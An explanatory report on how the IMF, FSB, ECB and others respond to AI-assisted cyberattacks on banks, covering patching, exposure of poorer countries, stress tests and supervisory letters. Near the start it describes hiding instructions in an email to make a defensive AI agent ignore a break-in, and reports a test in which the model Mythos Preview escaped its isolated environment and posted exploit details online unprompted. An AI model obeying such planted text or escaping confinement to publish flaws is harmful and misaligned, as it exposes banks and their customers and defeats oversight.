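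Governance includes deciding what the AI may see and do, and who is responsible for its mistakes. A model that searches a bank's code produces a list of unpatched flaws, which would be very useful to a thief. Adrian and colleagues warn that AI systems can also give attackers more targets. For example, an intruder could trick a defensive AI agent into ignoring a break-in by hiding instructions in an email the agent reads.

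An AI system can also do damage without an attacker. Adrian and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Mythos Preview escaped its isolated environment and reached the internet. It then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being told to. If a model used to defend a bank did the same, it could expose flaws the bank had not yet patched. Martin reports that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, is studying how financial firms can safely use frontier models for defence.

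AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws. The security company Veracode, cited by The Hacker News, found that AI introduced a security risk in about 44 percent of code-generation tasks. Those tasks covered code in general, so the rate for patches may differ. The finding is still a good reason to have someone review a patch before it goes into a payment system, even though the review takes time.

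Human oversight also slows the response to intruders. An AI system that can disconnect machines without human approval may stop an intruder in seconds, but a false alarm could shut down payments. Security tools often have deep access to the machines they protect, so their mistakes can be unusually disruptive, as with the faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software in 2024.

A bank could let the AI disconnect a single laptop on its own but require a person's approval before it acts on the payment system. Someone then has to be available at any hour to approve such actions. After the autumn attacks in South Korea, regulators found that some financial firms had no round-the-clock monitoring.

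## Why might emerging and developing economies be more exposed?

The IMF thinks AI-assisted attacks could hurt banks in poorer countries more, mainly because these banks use much of the same software as banks in rich countries but usually have fewer specialists and less money to keep it safe. There is fairly good evidence that poorer countries are less prepared, but much less that attackers hit them more often, and the recorded incidents suggest the opposite.

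In the May article's only sentence on the subject, the IMF wrote that emerging and developing economies, its term for middle-income and low-income countries, "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses", because their resources are often more limited. The IMF presented this as a possibility and gave no estimate of how much more exposed they might be. These countries also vary widely, and include India, which has its own government cybersecurity agency, as well as Malawi and Lesotho.

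### The same software, repaired more slowly

Banks everywhere can get a patch for a widely used program at about the same time, but a bank with few technical staff may take longer to install it, according to the June Note by Adrian and colleagues.

Suppose two banks run the same database program. One installs a patch three days after its release. The other takes 30 days, because only two people look after all its systems. If attackers need 25 days to build an exploit, the fast bank is never open to attack and the slow one is open for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to half a day, the fast bank is open for 2.5 days and the slow one for 29.5. The difference between them grows from five days to 27, even though neither bank has become slower.

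Banks that use custom software may have to wait for the vendor to write a patch before they can install it. Poorer countries rely more on small vendors for such software, and a vendor with a dozen programmers may need weeks to write a fix. In *Cybersecurity and geopolitical risks in financial markets*, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, calls small and medium-sized firms the weakest link in supply chains and describes attackers shifting to smaller suppliers to reach their customers.

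Adrian and colleagues list AI's limited success against custom software as a mitigating factor, along with compensating controls, which are safeguards that limit the damage while a flaw remains unpatched. For example, a bank that can't yet patch its payments program could have a person approve every large transfer.

Poorer countries also have fewer supervisors who could notice that a bank is months behind on its patches. Their banks depend more on outside providers and are more exposed to a single breakdown that stops everything. An attack on an American cloud company could therefore stop a bank in Africa that the attackers never meant to hit. But a large cloud company may also protect a small bank's data better than the bank could.

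The last disadvantage the Note lists is that emerging and developing economies have less access to the most advanced AI tools for defence. The World Bank (2024) also points to gaps in their laws and how quickly they are going digital.

All of this is plausible, but Adrian and colleagues don't measure it. For instance, they don't give average patching times for rich and poor countries, so readers of the Note can't tell whether the typical difference is two days or two months.

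### What 74 countries told the IMF

The IMF's best figures on preparedness come from a survey of central banks and financial supervisors in 74 emerging and developing economies, half of them low-income. The IMF first ran the survey in 2021 and followed up in 2023. Its 43 questions covered topics such as strategy, regulation, testing and incident reporting. Barbosa and colleagues published the results in the April 2024 chapter.

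| What the country has | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| A requirement for regular cyber tests and exercises | 72% |
| A data privacy law | 54% |
| A specialised unit for supervising cyber risk | 50% |
| A system for reporting cyber incidents | 49% |
| A national and financial-sector cyber strategy | 47% |
| Financial firms that systematically share information on threats | 28% |
| Cyber risk in its stress tests | 27% |
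| A map of the main technological and service links between financial institutions | 8% |

About six of the 74 countries, or 8 percent, had mapped which institutions share which technology and services. This figure matters more for the IMF's warning than the 47 percent it emphasises, because supervisors in the other countries might find out that ten banks use the same supplier only when all ten stop working. In 38 percent of countries, supervisors said several or most of their financial institutions were moving to the cloud, up from 27 percent in 2021. Almost half of the supervisors had the power to examine outside suppliers.

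Barbosa and colleagues combined the answers into an index from zero to five, where five is roughly the level of the United States. The average rose from 2.8 in 2021 to 3 in 2023. Half the countries scored below 3 and more than a fifth below 2. African and Asian countries scored lowest on average, while Latin America appeared to have improved. If the average kept rising by 0.1 points a year, it would take 20 years to reach the American level.

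The index measures how well prepared regulators are, not how well banks defend themselves. A bank in a country with no cyber strategy may still be well protected, perhaps because a large foreign bank owns it, and banks in a country with an excellent strategy may ignore that strategy. The 72 percent figure for countries that require regular tests also overstates preparedness, because only 22 percent of countries actively manage such tests.

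The authorities were also describing their own work and had some reason to be generous, so outside assessments are a useful check. IMF and World Bank assessments of cybersecurity in individual countries' financial sectors have often found similar gaps in strategy, testing and incident reporting, and bank boards that know too little about the subject. The assessments covered some rich countries, such as Sweden and the United Kingdom, so not all the gaps were in poor ones.

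The survey predates Mythos Preview by about three years, and the June Note gives no newer round. Some of the 74 countries have probably improved since 2023, but attackers' tools have improved much faster than defences would at 0.1 points a year.

### Why rich countries record more attacks

Barbosa and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023, a larger share of listed companies had a recorded cyber incident in advanced economies than in poorer countries, and that American financial firms were especially exposed. This suggests that weak defences are not the only factor in how many incidents a country suffers.

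They also looked at what makes an incident more likely, using data on 16,945 firms in 42 countries from 2014 to 2022. One factor was a country's level of telecommunications, measured by a United Nations index of internet users, mobile phones and broadband connections. For an otherwise average firm, the chance of a recorded incident in a given year rose from 0.5 percent at the level of Madagascar or Malawi to more than 2 percent at the level of Spain.

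Poorer countries record fewer cyberattacks partly because a bank that keeps paper records and has no website gives a hacker little to attack, and partly because rich countries have more money to steal. But some of the difference probably comes from under-reporting, since poorer countries are particularly likely to lack disclosure rules.

An invented example shows how much these two things can distort the comparison. Each country has 1,000 firms.

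| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that depend on the internet | 900 | 300 |
| Firms that attackers hit in a year | 36 | 18 |
| Attacks that become public | 24 | 6 |
| Recorded attacks as a share of all firms | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Actual attacks as a share of internet-dependent firms | 4% | 6% |

On the public record, firms in the richer country look four times as likely to be hit, but among firms that depend on the internet, those in the poorer country are one and a half times as likely to be hit. Nobody knows how many attacks go unreported, so the real numbers could just as well favour the poorer country, and the IMF's data can't show whether attackers prefer weaker countries.

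Poorer countries have reason to worry about the future. Barbosa and colleagues found that better telecommunications were associated with more incidents, and stronger cyber laws with fewer. A country that moves its banking onto mobile phones before it has the laws and the specialists therefore takes on the added risk without the protection. The OECD similarly describes "heightened systemic risk" in developing economies that are going digital rapidly. However, its annex on Southeast Asia draws on the same commercial database as the IMF, so its incident counts have the same gaps.

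Disclosed cyber incidents have also grown faster than average in some emerging and developing economies. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* reports average growth of 21 percent a year worldwide over about a decade, and 25 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, the fastest-growing region. Over ten years, growth of 21 percent multiplies the annual count by almost seven, and growth of 25 percent by more than nine. The World Bank (2024) separately gives growth of 37 percent for upper-middle-income countries, presumably also per year. Some of this growth may reflect better disclosure rather than more attacks, and a low starting point makes fast growth easier.

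AI could also change which targets are worth attacking. Suppose each attempted break-in costs $20,000 in expert time and one in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $200,000, so an attacker will ignore a small bank if they expect to steal only $50,000 from it. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $1,000, each success costs $10,000, and the small bank becomes a profitable target. On this reasoning, poorer countries have had some protection because there was less to steal, and cheaper attacks remove it. The attacks on more than 400 financial targets in Latin America this year are consistent with that, but the clearest case of AI-assisted attacks on banks is still South Korea, which the IMF counts as an advanced economy.

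The World Bank notes that protest and espionage motivate a larger share of cyber incidents in emerging markets than in rich countries, although financial gain is still the main motive. An attacker with a political aim may target a bank even if it has little money.

### Bangladesh, Chile and Lesotho

In February 2016, hackers stole login credentials from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used them to send false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account. The orders went through SWIFT, the messaging network that more than 11,000 financial institutions use to send each other payment instructions. The New York Fed blocked orders worth $850 million, but about $101 million went to accounts abroad, and $81 million of that passed through casinos, which made it hard to trace.

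This was one of many attacks that used false SWIFT messages, and Barbosa and colleagues report that many of them targeted banks in emerging and developing economies. That is better evidence for the IMF's claim than the general incident counts, because the attackers seem to have looked for weaker banks in the network. The hackers broke into a bank in Dhaka and tried to take almost a billion dollars held in New York. A poorly defended bank can therefore create problems for the banks it deals with in other countries.

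The aftermath also shows that shared rules can help. SWIFT introduced security standards for its users later in 2016, and the attacks have been less successful since 2019. But in May 2018, hackers still stole $10 million from Banco de Chile and attacked 9,000 of its computers and 500 servers to hide the theft. The bank suspended operations at 400 branches for two weeks to secure its accounts, which probably hurt customers more than the theft did.

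In December 2023, a cyberattack on the national payment system of Lesotho, a country of about two million people, prevented local banks from sending money to each other. The attackers didn't need to break into each bank to disrupt payments between banks across the country. This is closer to the IMF's scenario of disrupted payments than the outages at 60 US credit unions around the same time, which most Americans would not have noticed.

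The attack in Lesotho, however, hardly affected the rest of the world. An attack can be a disaster for a small country without threatening the global financial system, and the IMF's sentence about exposure does not distinguish between these two concerns. The global danger comes mainly from links like the one in the Bangladesh case, or from an attack on a large emerging economy such as Brazil or India.

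A cyberattack can severely damage a country's economy even when banks are not the main victims. Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a major cyber incident in 2022, and the World Bank estimates the losses at up to 2.4 percent of the country's annual output. Losses of that size, equivalent to about $700 billion in the US economy, leave a government with less money to rescue a bank.

None of these four attacks needed frontier AI. They are evidence of how smaller financial systems and economies suffer, not of what AI adds.

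### Who gets the defensive tools?

At the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok, held from October 12 to 18, 2026, Georgieva was more definite than the May article, which had used the word "may". According to *مديرة صندوق النقد* (2026), a report in the Egyptian newspaper El Dostor, she stressed the danger to developing and emerging economies and said that their digital systems were not prepared for cyberattacks.

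Bo Li, an IMF deputy managing director, chaired a discussion on AI and cyber risk whose panel included a deputy governor of Brazil's central bank, the chair of Switzerland's financial regulator and Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs. bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026) lists unequal access to defensive tools among the risks to banks, along with faster attacks and shared suppliers.

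Sellitto urged governments, technology companies and banks to find and fix flaws together over the next 12 months, while defenders still have some advantage. Part of that advantage comes from requiring users to prove their identity before they can use certain AI capabilities. He was not predicting a major attack after 12 months, but a year is very little time for a supervisor that has yet to hire its first cyber specialist. The identity checks that keep criminals out also add another procedure for small banks.

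Access to the restricted models has been narrow. By June, Anthropic had extended Mythos Preview to organisations in more than 15 countries, while the IMF has 191 members. Adrian and colleagues warn that advanced defensive tools may remain "geographically and institutionally concentrated". EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank sees unequal access to advanced models as a risk in rich countries too, even for banks with strong cybersecurity.

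How much this matters depends on the software. If a company with early access finds a flaw in a popular operating system, a bank in Malawi can install the same patch as a bank in New York. But a large American software company is unlikely to search for flaws in a payments program that only four banks in one country use, so the vendor or the banks need a capable model of their own. Adrian and colleagues therefore advise poorer countries to spend their scarce computing power on local financial software, especially the programs behind payment systems and other shared infrastructure.

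Banks may not need a restricted model to find flaws in their code, since publicly available models can already do this and many banks could afford to run them. They may find it harder to pay someone who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm and write a safe fix. If so, giving a bank a better model without more staff would mostly add to its list of unfixed flaws.

The IMF has mostly helped supervisors build skills and write rules. It runs regional workshops and sends experts to individual countries. About two-thirds of its cyber-related projects for regulators and supervisors between 2021 and 2023 were in Africa and Asia, the regions with the lowest scores. It has also produced a toolkit for supervisors, with a model regulation, a method for assessing risk and a manual, which can save a small authority from writing its own rules from scratch. The June Note calls for more technical assistance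 and for simpler frameworks that suit tight budgets, but announces no new money and no arrangement for giving poorer countries access to advanced models.

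## What does the IMF want governments and supervisors to do?

The IMF wants governments and supervisors to assume that some attacks on banks will succeed, and to make sure that the damage is limited and the banks recover quickly. Its technical advice is sound and mostly predates Mythos Preview. The IMF is vaguer about how to control AI developers or get rival countries to cooperate. None of its advice is binding on banks or governments.

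The IMF set three priorities in May. The first is strong resilience standards, which are rules on how well a bank must withstand an attack and how fast it must recover. The second is supervision of how shocks spread. A supervisor would still check Bank A's defences, but would also ask which other banks would run short of cash if Bank A couldn't make payments for two days. The third is for governments and companies to share information about threats and respond to incidents together, so that the first bank to notice a new attack can warn the others within the hour.

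### Planning for a break-in

These priorities rest on the premise that defences "will inevitably be breached". Suppose a bank stops 99.9 percent of serious attempts to break in. If it faces 100 attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If AI makes attempts so cheap that the bank faces 2,000, the chance rises to 86 percent. Even if the bank then halves the share of attempts that get through, the chance is still 63 percent.

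The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every attempt as independent, whereas a bank that blocks an attack once will usually block an identical copy. But if 100 banks in a country each have a 10 percent chance of a break-in, at least one break-in is almost certain. The premise is therefore safe for a financial system, though a single well-defended bank may go years without a serious breach.

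### Stopping an intruder from moving on

In their June Note, Adrian and colleagues want banks to limit the damage a break-in could do (its "blast radius") and an intruder's spread from one system to the next ("lateral movement"). Banks would do this by dividing their networks into separate parts, restricting what each user can reach, and adopting "zero trust", which means checking every request even when it comes from inside the network.

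An invented bank has 1,000 computers, and an intruder has stolen the password of someone in its marketing department.

| | Flat network | Divided network |
|---|---|---|
| Computers the employee's laptop can contact | all 1,000 | 40 in the marketing department |
| What the stolen password opens | most internal programs | marketing files |
| When the bank checks the user | once, at login | at every request |
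| Route to the payment system | direct | through two guarded gateways |
| Backups | on the same network | on a separate network with different passwords |

On the flat network, the intruder can try known flaws on all 1,000 computers until he breaks into one, then lock the payment system and delete the backups. If the network is divided, he can at first reach only 40 computers, which hold nothing the bank needs to make payments. Checking every request helps particularly against stolen passwords, because the bank can refuse a request for the customer ledger from a marketing account on an unfamiliar laptop, even if the password is correct.

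If the intruder has a one-in-four chance of getting through each gateway unnoticed, the chance of getting through both is one in 16, but only if the gateways have different weaknesses. If both run the same firewall software, one flaw may open both, and the chance goes back to one in four. Thousands of banks may also use that firewall, so a product that stops attacks from spreading inside each bank can itself be a shared weakness.

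Because AI weakens barriers that merely slow an intruder down, removing a connection that nobody needs is a better defence than guarding it.

Containment does little if the attacker breaks into the payment system directly or takes down the bank's cloud supplier. A bank may also have to disconnect its own payment system to stop an intruder, which leaves other banks waiting for its payments just as a successful attack would. This is one reason the IMF so strongly emphasises fast recovery.

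### Seven actions for national authorities

The June Note turns the May priorities into seven actions. Two have misleading titles. The one on "AI-specific disclosure" is about banks reporting cyber incidents, and the one on "frontier AI monitoring capacity" is mostly about whether supervisors and banks have enough money and staff.

Adrian and colleagues want central banks, which already track debt, asset prices and banks' capital, to track signs of cyber risk too. These include how many banks depend on each cloud company and whether AI models have become skilled enough to leave defenders much less time to respond. A central bank could, for instance, review its emergency plans whenever a new model completes a simulated attack that earlier ones could not. Supervisors would also check that each bank's security spending matches its importance to the financial system, and that they themselves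 have enough specialists to judge this.

A third action is stronger oversight of cloud and AI providers. A bank may sensibly plan to move to cloud company B if cloud company A fails, but if 30 banks have the same plan, company B may not have room for them all. Only an authority that sees all 30 plans can notice this. The Note recommends that supervisors look for such shared dependencies, judge how easily banks could replace a provider, and assess the provider's own resilience where the law allows. Many supervisors have power over banks but not over the technology companies that serve them.

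Under the action on reporting, banks would have to notify supervisors promptly of serious incidents, name the services and suppliers affected, and give updates on recovery. Suppose the same flawed program causes trouble at two banks on the same morning. If one reports an "IT outage" and the other "suspected fraud", and neither names the program, the problems will look unrelated to the supervisor. A common form with a field for the program's name would let the supervisor warn every other bank that uses it.

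Adrian and colleagues also want better coordination within and between countries. Within a country, a central body would plan and practise with energy, telecoms and cloud companies as well as banks. A power company would then know before a crisis which data centres the payment system needs, and banks would know whom to call. Between countries, they want common baseline safeguards and AI safety tests with comparable results, so that everyone's safety does not depend on the country with the weakest rules. They don't say who would set the tests or enforce the safeguards.

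The remaining action is to expand cyber exercises, which is the most original part of the Note.

Much of the IMF's other advice is not new. In 2024, Barbosa and colleagues called for national cyber strategies, better incident reporting and holding board members responsible for their firms' cybersecurity. *Good Practices in Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision* (Gaidosch, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which the IMF published three months before Mythos Preview, recommended systematic testing, oversight of suppliers and simulation exercises. The OECD also recommends stress tests and closer oversight of suppliers. This agreement gives some reason to think the measures would be worth having even if AI turned out to matter less than the IMF fears.

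Gaidosch and colleagues also advise mixing principles with precise rules. A principle might require a bank to patch serious flaws "without undue delay", while a precise rule might give it 14 days. The precise rule is easier to enforce, especially at a bank with few specialists. But if attackers start building exploits in hours, a bank can obey the 14-day rule and still be exposed for almost two weeks.

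### Testing the outage and the market together

Banks and supervisors have much more experience with capital stress tests than with cyber ones. The tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Capital stress test | Cyber stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Typical scenario | a deep recession | an attack that destroys the payment database |
| Main question | Would the bank have enough capital left? | How soon could the bank provide vital services again? |
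| Main result | a capital ratio | hours or days, and how much data is lost |
| Usual remedy | more capital | better backups, spare systems, practice |

A cyber stress test normally assumes that an attack has succeeded. The bank may then have to show that its backups are complete and that staff can rebuild the system from them. More capital would do little for a bank that fails, because its problem is missing data.

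Adrian and colleagues want authorities to simulate an outage and its financial effects in the same exercise. Testing the two separately can miss a problem.

Bank A aims to restore its payment system within three days of an attack, and passes its cyber test by doing so. Bank B has $9 billion in cash and relies on the $4 billion it normally receives from Bank A each day to make its own payments. It passes its liquidity test, which assumes that some depositors leave but other banks pay on time.

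When the attack comes, Bank B is down to $1 billion after two days and $3 billion short on the third. Both banks passed, but Bank A's three-day target was a day too long for Bank B. If nine banks are in Bank B's position, they need to raise $27 billion on the same day. A joint exercise could test how their bond sales would affect prices and whether the central bank could lend to them in time. The Note adds that central banks' own emergency plans should cover cyberattacks, including how they would supply cash during one.

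The financial half of such a test would be much less reliable than the technical half, because its result depends heavily on what the supervisor assumes about how many depositors would leave after an attack worse than any so far. Nobody can measure that, whereas a bank can measure how long it takes to rebuild a server. A joint test is therefore more useful for finding the longest outage that other banks could tolerate under several assumptions than for forecasting losses.

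Publishing the results is also harder. Supervisors can publish each bank's capital ratio to put pressure on weak banks, but a list of the banks that recover most slowly would help attackers choose a target.

### Why banks may spend too little

To stay in business, a bank has good reasons to defend itself without being told to. Adrian and colleagues argue that it will still do less than society needs, because it pays the full cost of its security while others bear part of the harm when that security fails. IMF staff made a similar argument in a 2017 working paper.

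Suppose a bank could divide its network for $10 million a year, which would cut the yearly chance of a severe attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. Such an attack would cost the bank $600 million and cost everyone else $1.4 billion in late payments, lost sales and emergency borrowing.

| | Harm from a severe attack | Yearly benefit of cutting the chance by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| To the bank | $600 million | $6 million |
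| To everyone else | $1,400 million | $14 million |
| Total | $2,000 million | $20 million |

The bank would spend $10 million to save itself $6 million, so it leaves the network as it is, even though the same spending would bring society $20 million in benefits. Economists call this a market failure, and it is the standard argument for government intervention.

A government can correct it by requiring the divided network, or by fining the bank after an attack. A fine of $400 million would be enough here, because it would raise the bank's own cost to $1 billion and its yearly benefit from the protection to $10 million. Real penalties can be larger. The IMF noted in 2024 that Equifax had paid more than $1 billion in penalties after its 2017 breach, which affected about 150 million consumers. But a fine can't deter a bank much if the attack alone would bankrupt it, so rules set in advance suit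 the worst cases better.

This argument suggests that banks probably spend too little on security, but we can't tell from it how much more they should spend. The IMF doesn't estimate the harm that falls on others, and my invented $1.4 billion could be far too high or too low for a particular bank. Some security spending may also just send attackers to a less protected bank, in which case society gains less than the bank that spent the money.

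### Cost, overlapping rules and rivalry

The IMF concedes that controls to stop an attack from spreading are "often costly and complex". An old bank may not know which of its hundreds of programs exchange data, and if it blocks the wrong connection, it can stop its own payments. The IMF still considers these controls among the most effective available, and in its June Note it calls for security spending in proportion to a bank's importance and technology. This principle is reasonable, but without a cost estimate nobody can tell whether a small bank could afford to follow it.

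Overlapping rules also create extra work for banks. A bank that operates in ten countries may have to report one attack to ten authorities, on different forms and with different deadlines, while the same few specialists are trying to stop it. Adrian and colleagues want countries to use consistent definitions and thresholds for reporting, in line with international guidance. In 2025 the FSB published a common format for exchanging incident reports. It would save banks work if countries adopted it in place of their own forms, but would add work if countries required both.

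The IMF proposes less for AI developers. The Note calls the governance of frontier AI "largely voluntary and developer-led" and says that developers' own safety policies and access restrictions can't replace internationally coordinated oversight, but it does not propose a licence, a legal duty or a regulator. At the IMF's October meetings, Anthropic called on governments to adopt enforceable AI rules, according to bangkokbiznews. Anthropic's support weakens the claim that the industry would not accept binding rules, although a company that already spends heavily on safety might gain from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

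Financial supervisors couldn't write most of those rules. They can tell a bank which AI services it may use, but they usually can't control whether a developer publishes a model that criminals can download.

The hardest objection to international cooperation is that states are rivals. Countries that compete over AI have reasons to keep their best models and their knowledge of software flaws to themselves, and a report about an attack can reveal how vulnerable a country's banks are. The Note responds that cyber risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone, which shows why cooperation would be valuable but not why rivals would agree to it. The most useful measures don't require cooperation, however, because a country can make its banks divide their networks and test their backups whatever its rivals do.

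### Calls since June

In July, Adrian again called for system-wide exercises that include AI-enabled attacks, and for authorities to map which firms depend on which AI suppliers. He also called for minimum resilience standards for the most important providers. He warned governments against policies that favour a small set of approved AI companies, even indirectly, because these would make more banks depend on the same few suppliers.

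The warning is sensible but hard to reconcile with the minimum standards, because large companies can meet demanding standards more easily than small ones. Adrian recognises that authorities have to balance the advantages of known suppliers against the risk of depending on them too much, but he does not say what the right balance is.

The next major call came from the FSB, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On August 31 it published a letter from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies. According to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*, the focus on AI was a change from his two previous letters, which had concentrated on the Middle East conflict and private credit.

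In the FSB (2026) press release, "most immediate concern", the best-known phrase in the coverage, directly follows a sentence about the emergence of frontier models. It more naturally means that cyber risk is the most immediate of the concerns about frontier AI. The press release also warns about government debt, private credit and borrowed money in share markets, without ranking them below cyber risk. *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) took the phrase to mean that Bailey ranked cyber risk above every other threat to financial stability, and Martin reported it in much the same way.

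Stanciuc also says the IMF and the FSB independently reached the same ranking. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the IMF is a member of the FSB and the IMF's May article didn't rank cyber risk against other dangers.

Bailey's requests to financial firms closely resemble the IMF's. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) lists better management of vulnerabilities, faster response and recovery, and the ability to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines without even an operating system, which is much harder than restarting a server. Martin compares it with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure and restoring the systems could take years. Bailey also told firms to prepare for disruption at several firms or a shared supplier at once, the scenario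 at the centre of the IMF's warning.

He emphasised the AI models themselves more than the IMF did. He asked governments to prioritise the safe release and deployment of advanced models, and warned that many countries have no safeguards for this. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* describes his main concern as models improving faster than the safeguards around them. He made the request to finance ministers, who, unlike most supervisors, can at least propose laws. But the FSB itself promised only to look at what steps it could take within its mandate.

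Faster patching could cause trouble of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that Bailey warned of new operational problems if banks don't adapt their procedures for testing and changing software. If a supervisor only orders banks to patch in two days instead of ten, badly tested patches may cause more outages, so a shorter deadline needs to come with quicker testing and a reliable way to undo a bad update.

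By October, the IMF had reduced its advice on cyber risk to one of three broad priorities, alongside sustainable government debt and limits on borrowing in AI investment, private credit and other finance outside banks. Vamvakidis and Wu gave better incident reporting and more resilience testing as examples of stronger cyber defence, and also stressed preparing for a crisis and overseeing important suppliers. They added that action is urgent because high public debt and renewed inflation leave governments much less room than in the past to support the economy after a shock, a reason the May article did not give. 耿 and 刘 likewise write that the October report put resilience, transparency and preparation first because that room is limited.

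The recommendations in all of these documents are non-binding. The IMF examines cybersecurity when it assesses countries' financial sectors, so it can press its advice regularly, but governments can ignore it. The FSB agrees policies among its members and relies on them to implement those policies at home. A bank has to act only when required by a law, such as the EU's DORA, or by an order from its own supervisor.

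## What have the European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of India done?

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) have both told banks to look for weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers could use and to plan how to fix them. The RBI did this on April 27, 2026, ten days before the IMF's article, and the ECB set a deadline in a letter dated July 7. It is too early to tell whether banks are safer as a result. Neither authority can give a bank access to a restricted AI model.

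The ECB and the Reserve Bank of India both acted on their own initiative. The IMF can't give orders to either, and the Indian advisory came too early to be a response to the May article. The ECB attached a list of 13 pieces of outside guidance to its letter. They came from bodies such as Singapore's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies, and none came from the IMF.

### What each of them can make a bank do

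The ECB is the central bank for the countries that use the euro. Since 2014 it has also directly supervised their largest banks, while national authorities supervise the smaller ones. The ECB directly supervises 110 banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). It can inspect these banks, order them to fix a weakness, raise the capital they must hold, fine them and withdraw their licences. It enforces laws that the EU's legislators write.

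The RBI has a wider role in India than the ECB has in the euro area. It licenses and supervises commercial banks of every size, regulates payment companies, and can issue binding directions itself. When Mythos Preview appeared, the ECB had to rely on an existing EU law, while the RBI was able to write new rules within months.

### From an interview to a deadline

Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, gave the ECB's first detailed public response in a May 13 interview, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (ECB, 2026). He called Mythos Preview "a game-changer in cybersecurity" and said it could find and exploit flaws by itself, combine minor flaws into a serious attack, and turn a patch into an attack in hours instead of weeks.

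Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos Preview at that point. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," Elderson said. He advised them to use the AI tools they already had to search for flaws, and to watch what better-equipped banks were doing. For example, if an American bank with Mythos Preview suddenly replaces all its firewalls of one brand, a euro-area bank that uses the same brand has good reason to check its own.

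Elderson also wanted banks to fix minor flaws "right away", because attackers can combine them. That is sound in principle but hard to do, since a large bank may have thousands of such flaws and only one team to fix them.

At the end of May, the ECB told euro-area banks, which did not have the model, to speed up their technical fixes. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, noted that US regulators had set no formal expectations about AI by then, although several large American banks did have the model.

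Claudia Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's supervisory board, turned this advice into a requirement in her July 7 letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. She gave the chief executive of every bank that the ECB supervises directly until October 31 to submit an action plan. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, reports that the requirement also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. All four parent companies had access to Mythos Preview by May, so not every banking group that received the letter was in the position Elderson described.

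Each plan must set out concrete measures, the money and staff for them, who is responsible and when the work will be finished. Buch listed six areas for the plans to cover.

| Area | What the ECB suggests |
|---|---|
| Exposed systems (short term) | List all software, including open-source parts and suppliers' products. Reduce what the internet can reach and watch the rest. |
| Patching (short term) | Prepare for more patches, more often, with enough staff to test and install them. |
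| Detection (short term) | Watch access records and network traffic more closely for signs of a break-in. |
| Management and suppliers (short term) | Check that budgets and staffing are sufficient and that suppliers can patch fast enough. |
| Network design and old technology (longer term) | Divide networks, check every request, and replace products that their makers no longer support. |
| Recovery (longer term) | Test backups, practise for destructive attacks and cloud outages, and share information with other banks. |

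Buch was more realistic than Elderson about the order of the work. She told banks to start with the systems that outsiders can reach, such as websites and remote-login servers, then move on to cloud and internal systems. Suppose a bank has 2,000 open flaws, 200 of them in systems that face the internet, and can fix 200 a week. Fixing them in random order would leave about 100 of the exposed flaws open after five weeks, while fixing the exposed ones first would close them all in one week. This order helps less against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, and Buch reminded banks that attacks can also start from the inside.

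Buch also asked banks to look beyond their own computers and consider whether their lending policies still reflect the risk. For example, a bank might ask a hospital group how it backs up its records before lending it €50 million, because a long outage could leave the group unable to repay.

To free up time, the ECB postponed its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider delaying some inspections and less urgent repairs case by case. Postponing the questionnaire is sensible because the people who fill it in would often otherwise be fixing flaws. However, the ECB will have less routine data for five months on the IT risks it is worried about.

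The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a formal warning on the same day. It said the time to respond to an attack had shrunk from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*. No bank can test and install a patch in minutes, so banks have to rely on automatic detection and on cutting off infected machines. The ECB's president also chairs the Board, so the warning is not independent support for the ECB's view.

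### What DORA adds

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on technology risk that has applied to financial firms since January 2025, gives the ECB's letter more weight. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the ECB as using DORA to focus attention on cyber resilience. DORA already requires most of what a bank would need to do about Mythos, although the law doesn't mention it.

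DORA makes a bank's board responsible for managing technology risk. The bank has to know what systems it runs, protect them, detect intrusions and be able to recover. It must also send a first report on any major incident within four hours of deciding that the incident is major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it.

Banks that the authorities select must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least once every three years. The testers study how criminals or spies would approach that particular bank, then try to get in without most of its staff knowing that a test is under way. This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, but three years is a long gap. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow about 200-fold in the three years between tests. Supervisors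 can ask for more frequent tests.

DORA also covers suppliers. A bank's contracts for important services must let the bank and its supervisors inspect the supplier, and the bank stays fully responsible for work it outsources. European authorities can also directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to the financial sector, a power that many supervisors elsewhere lack.

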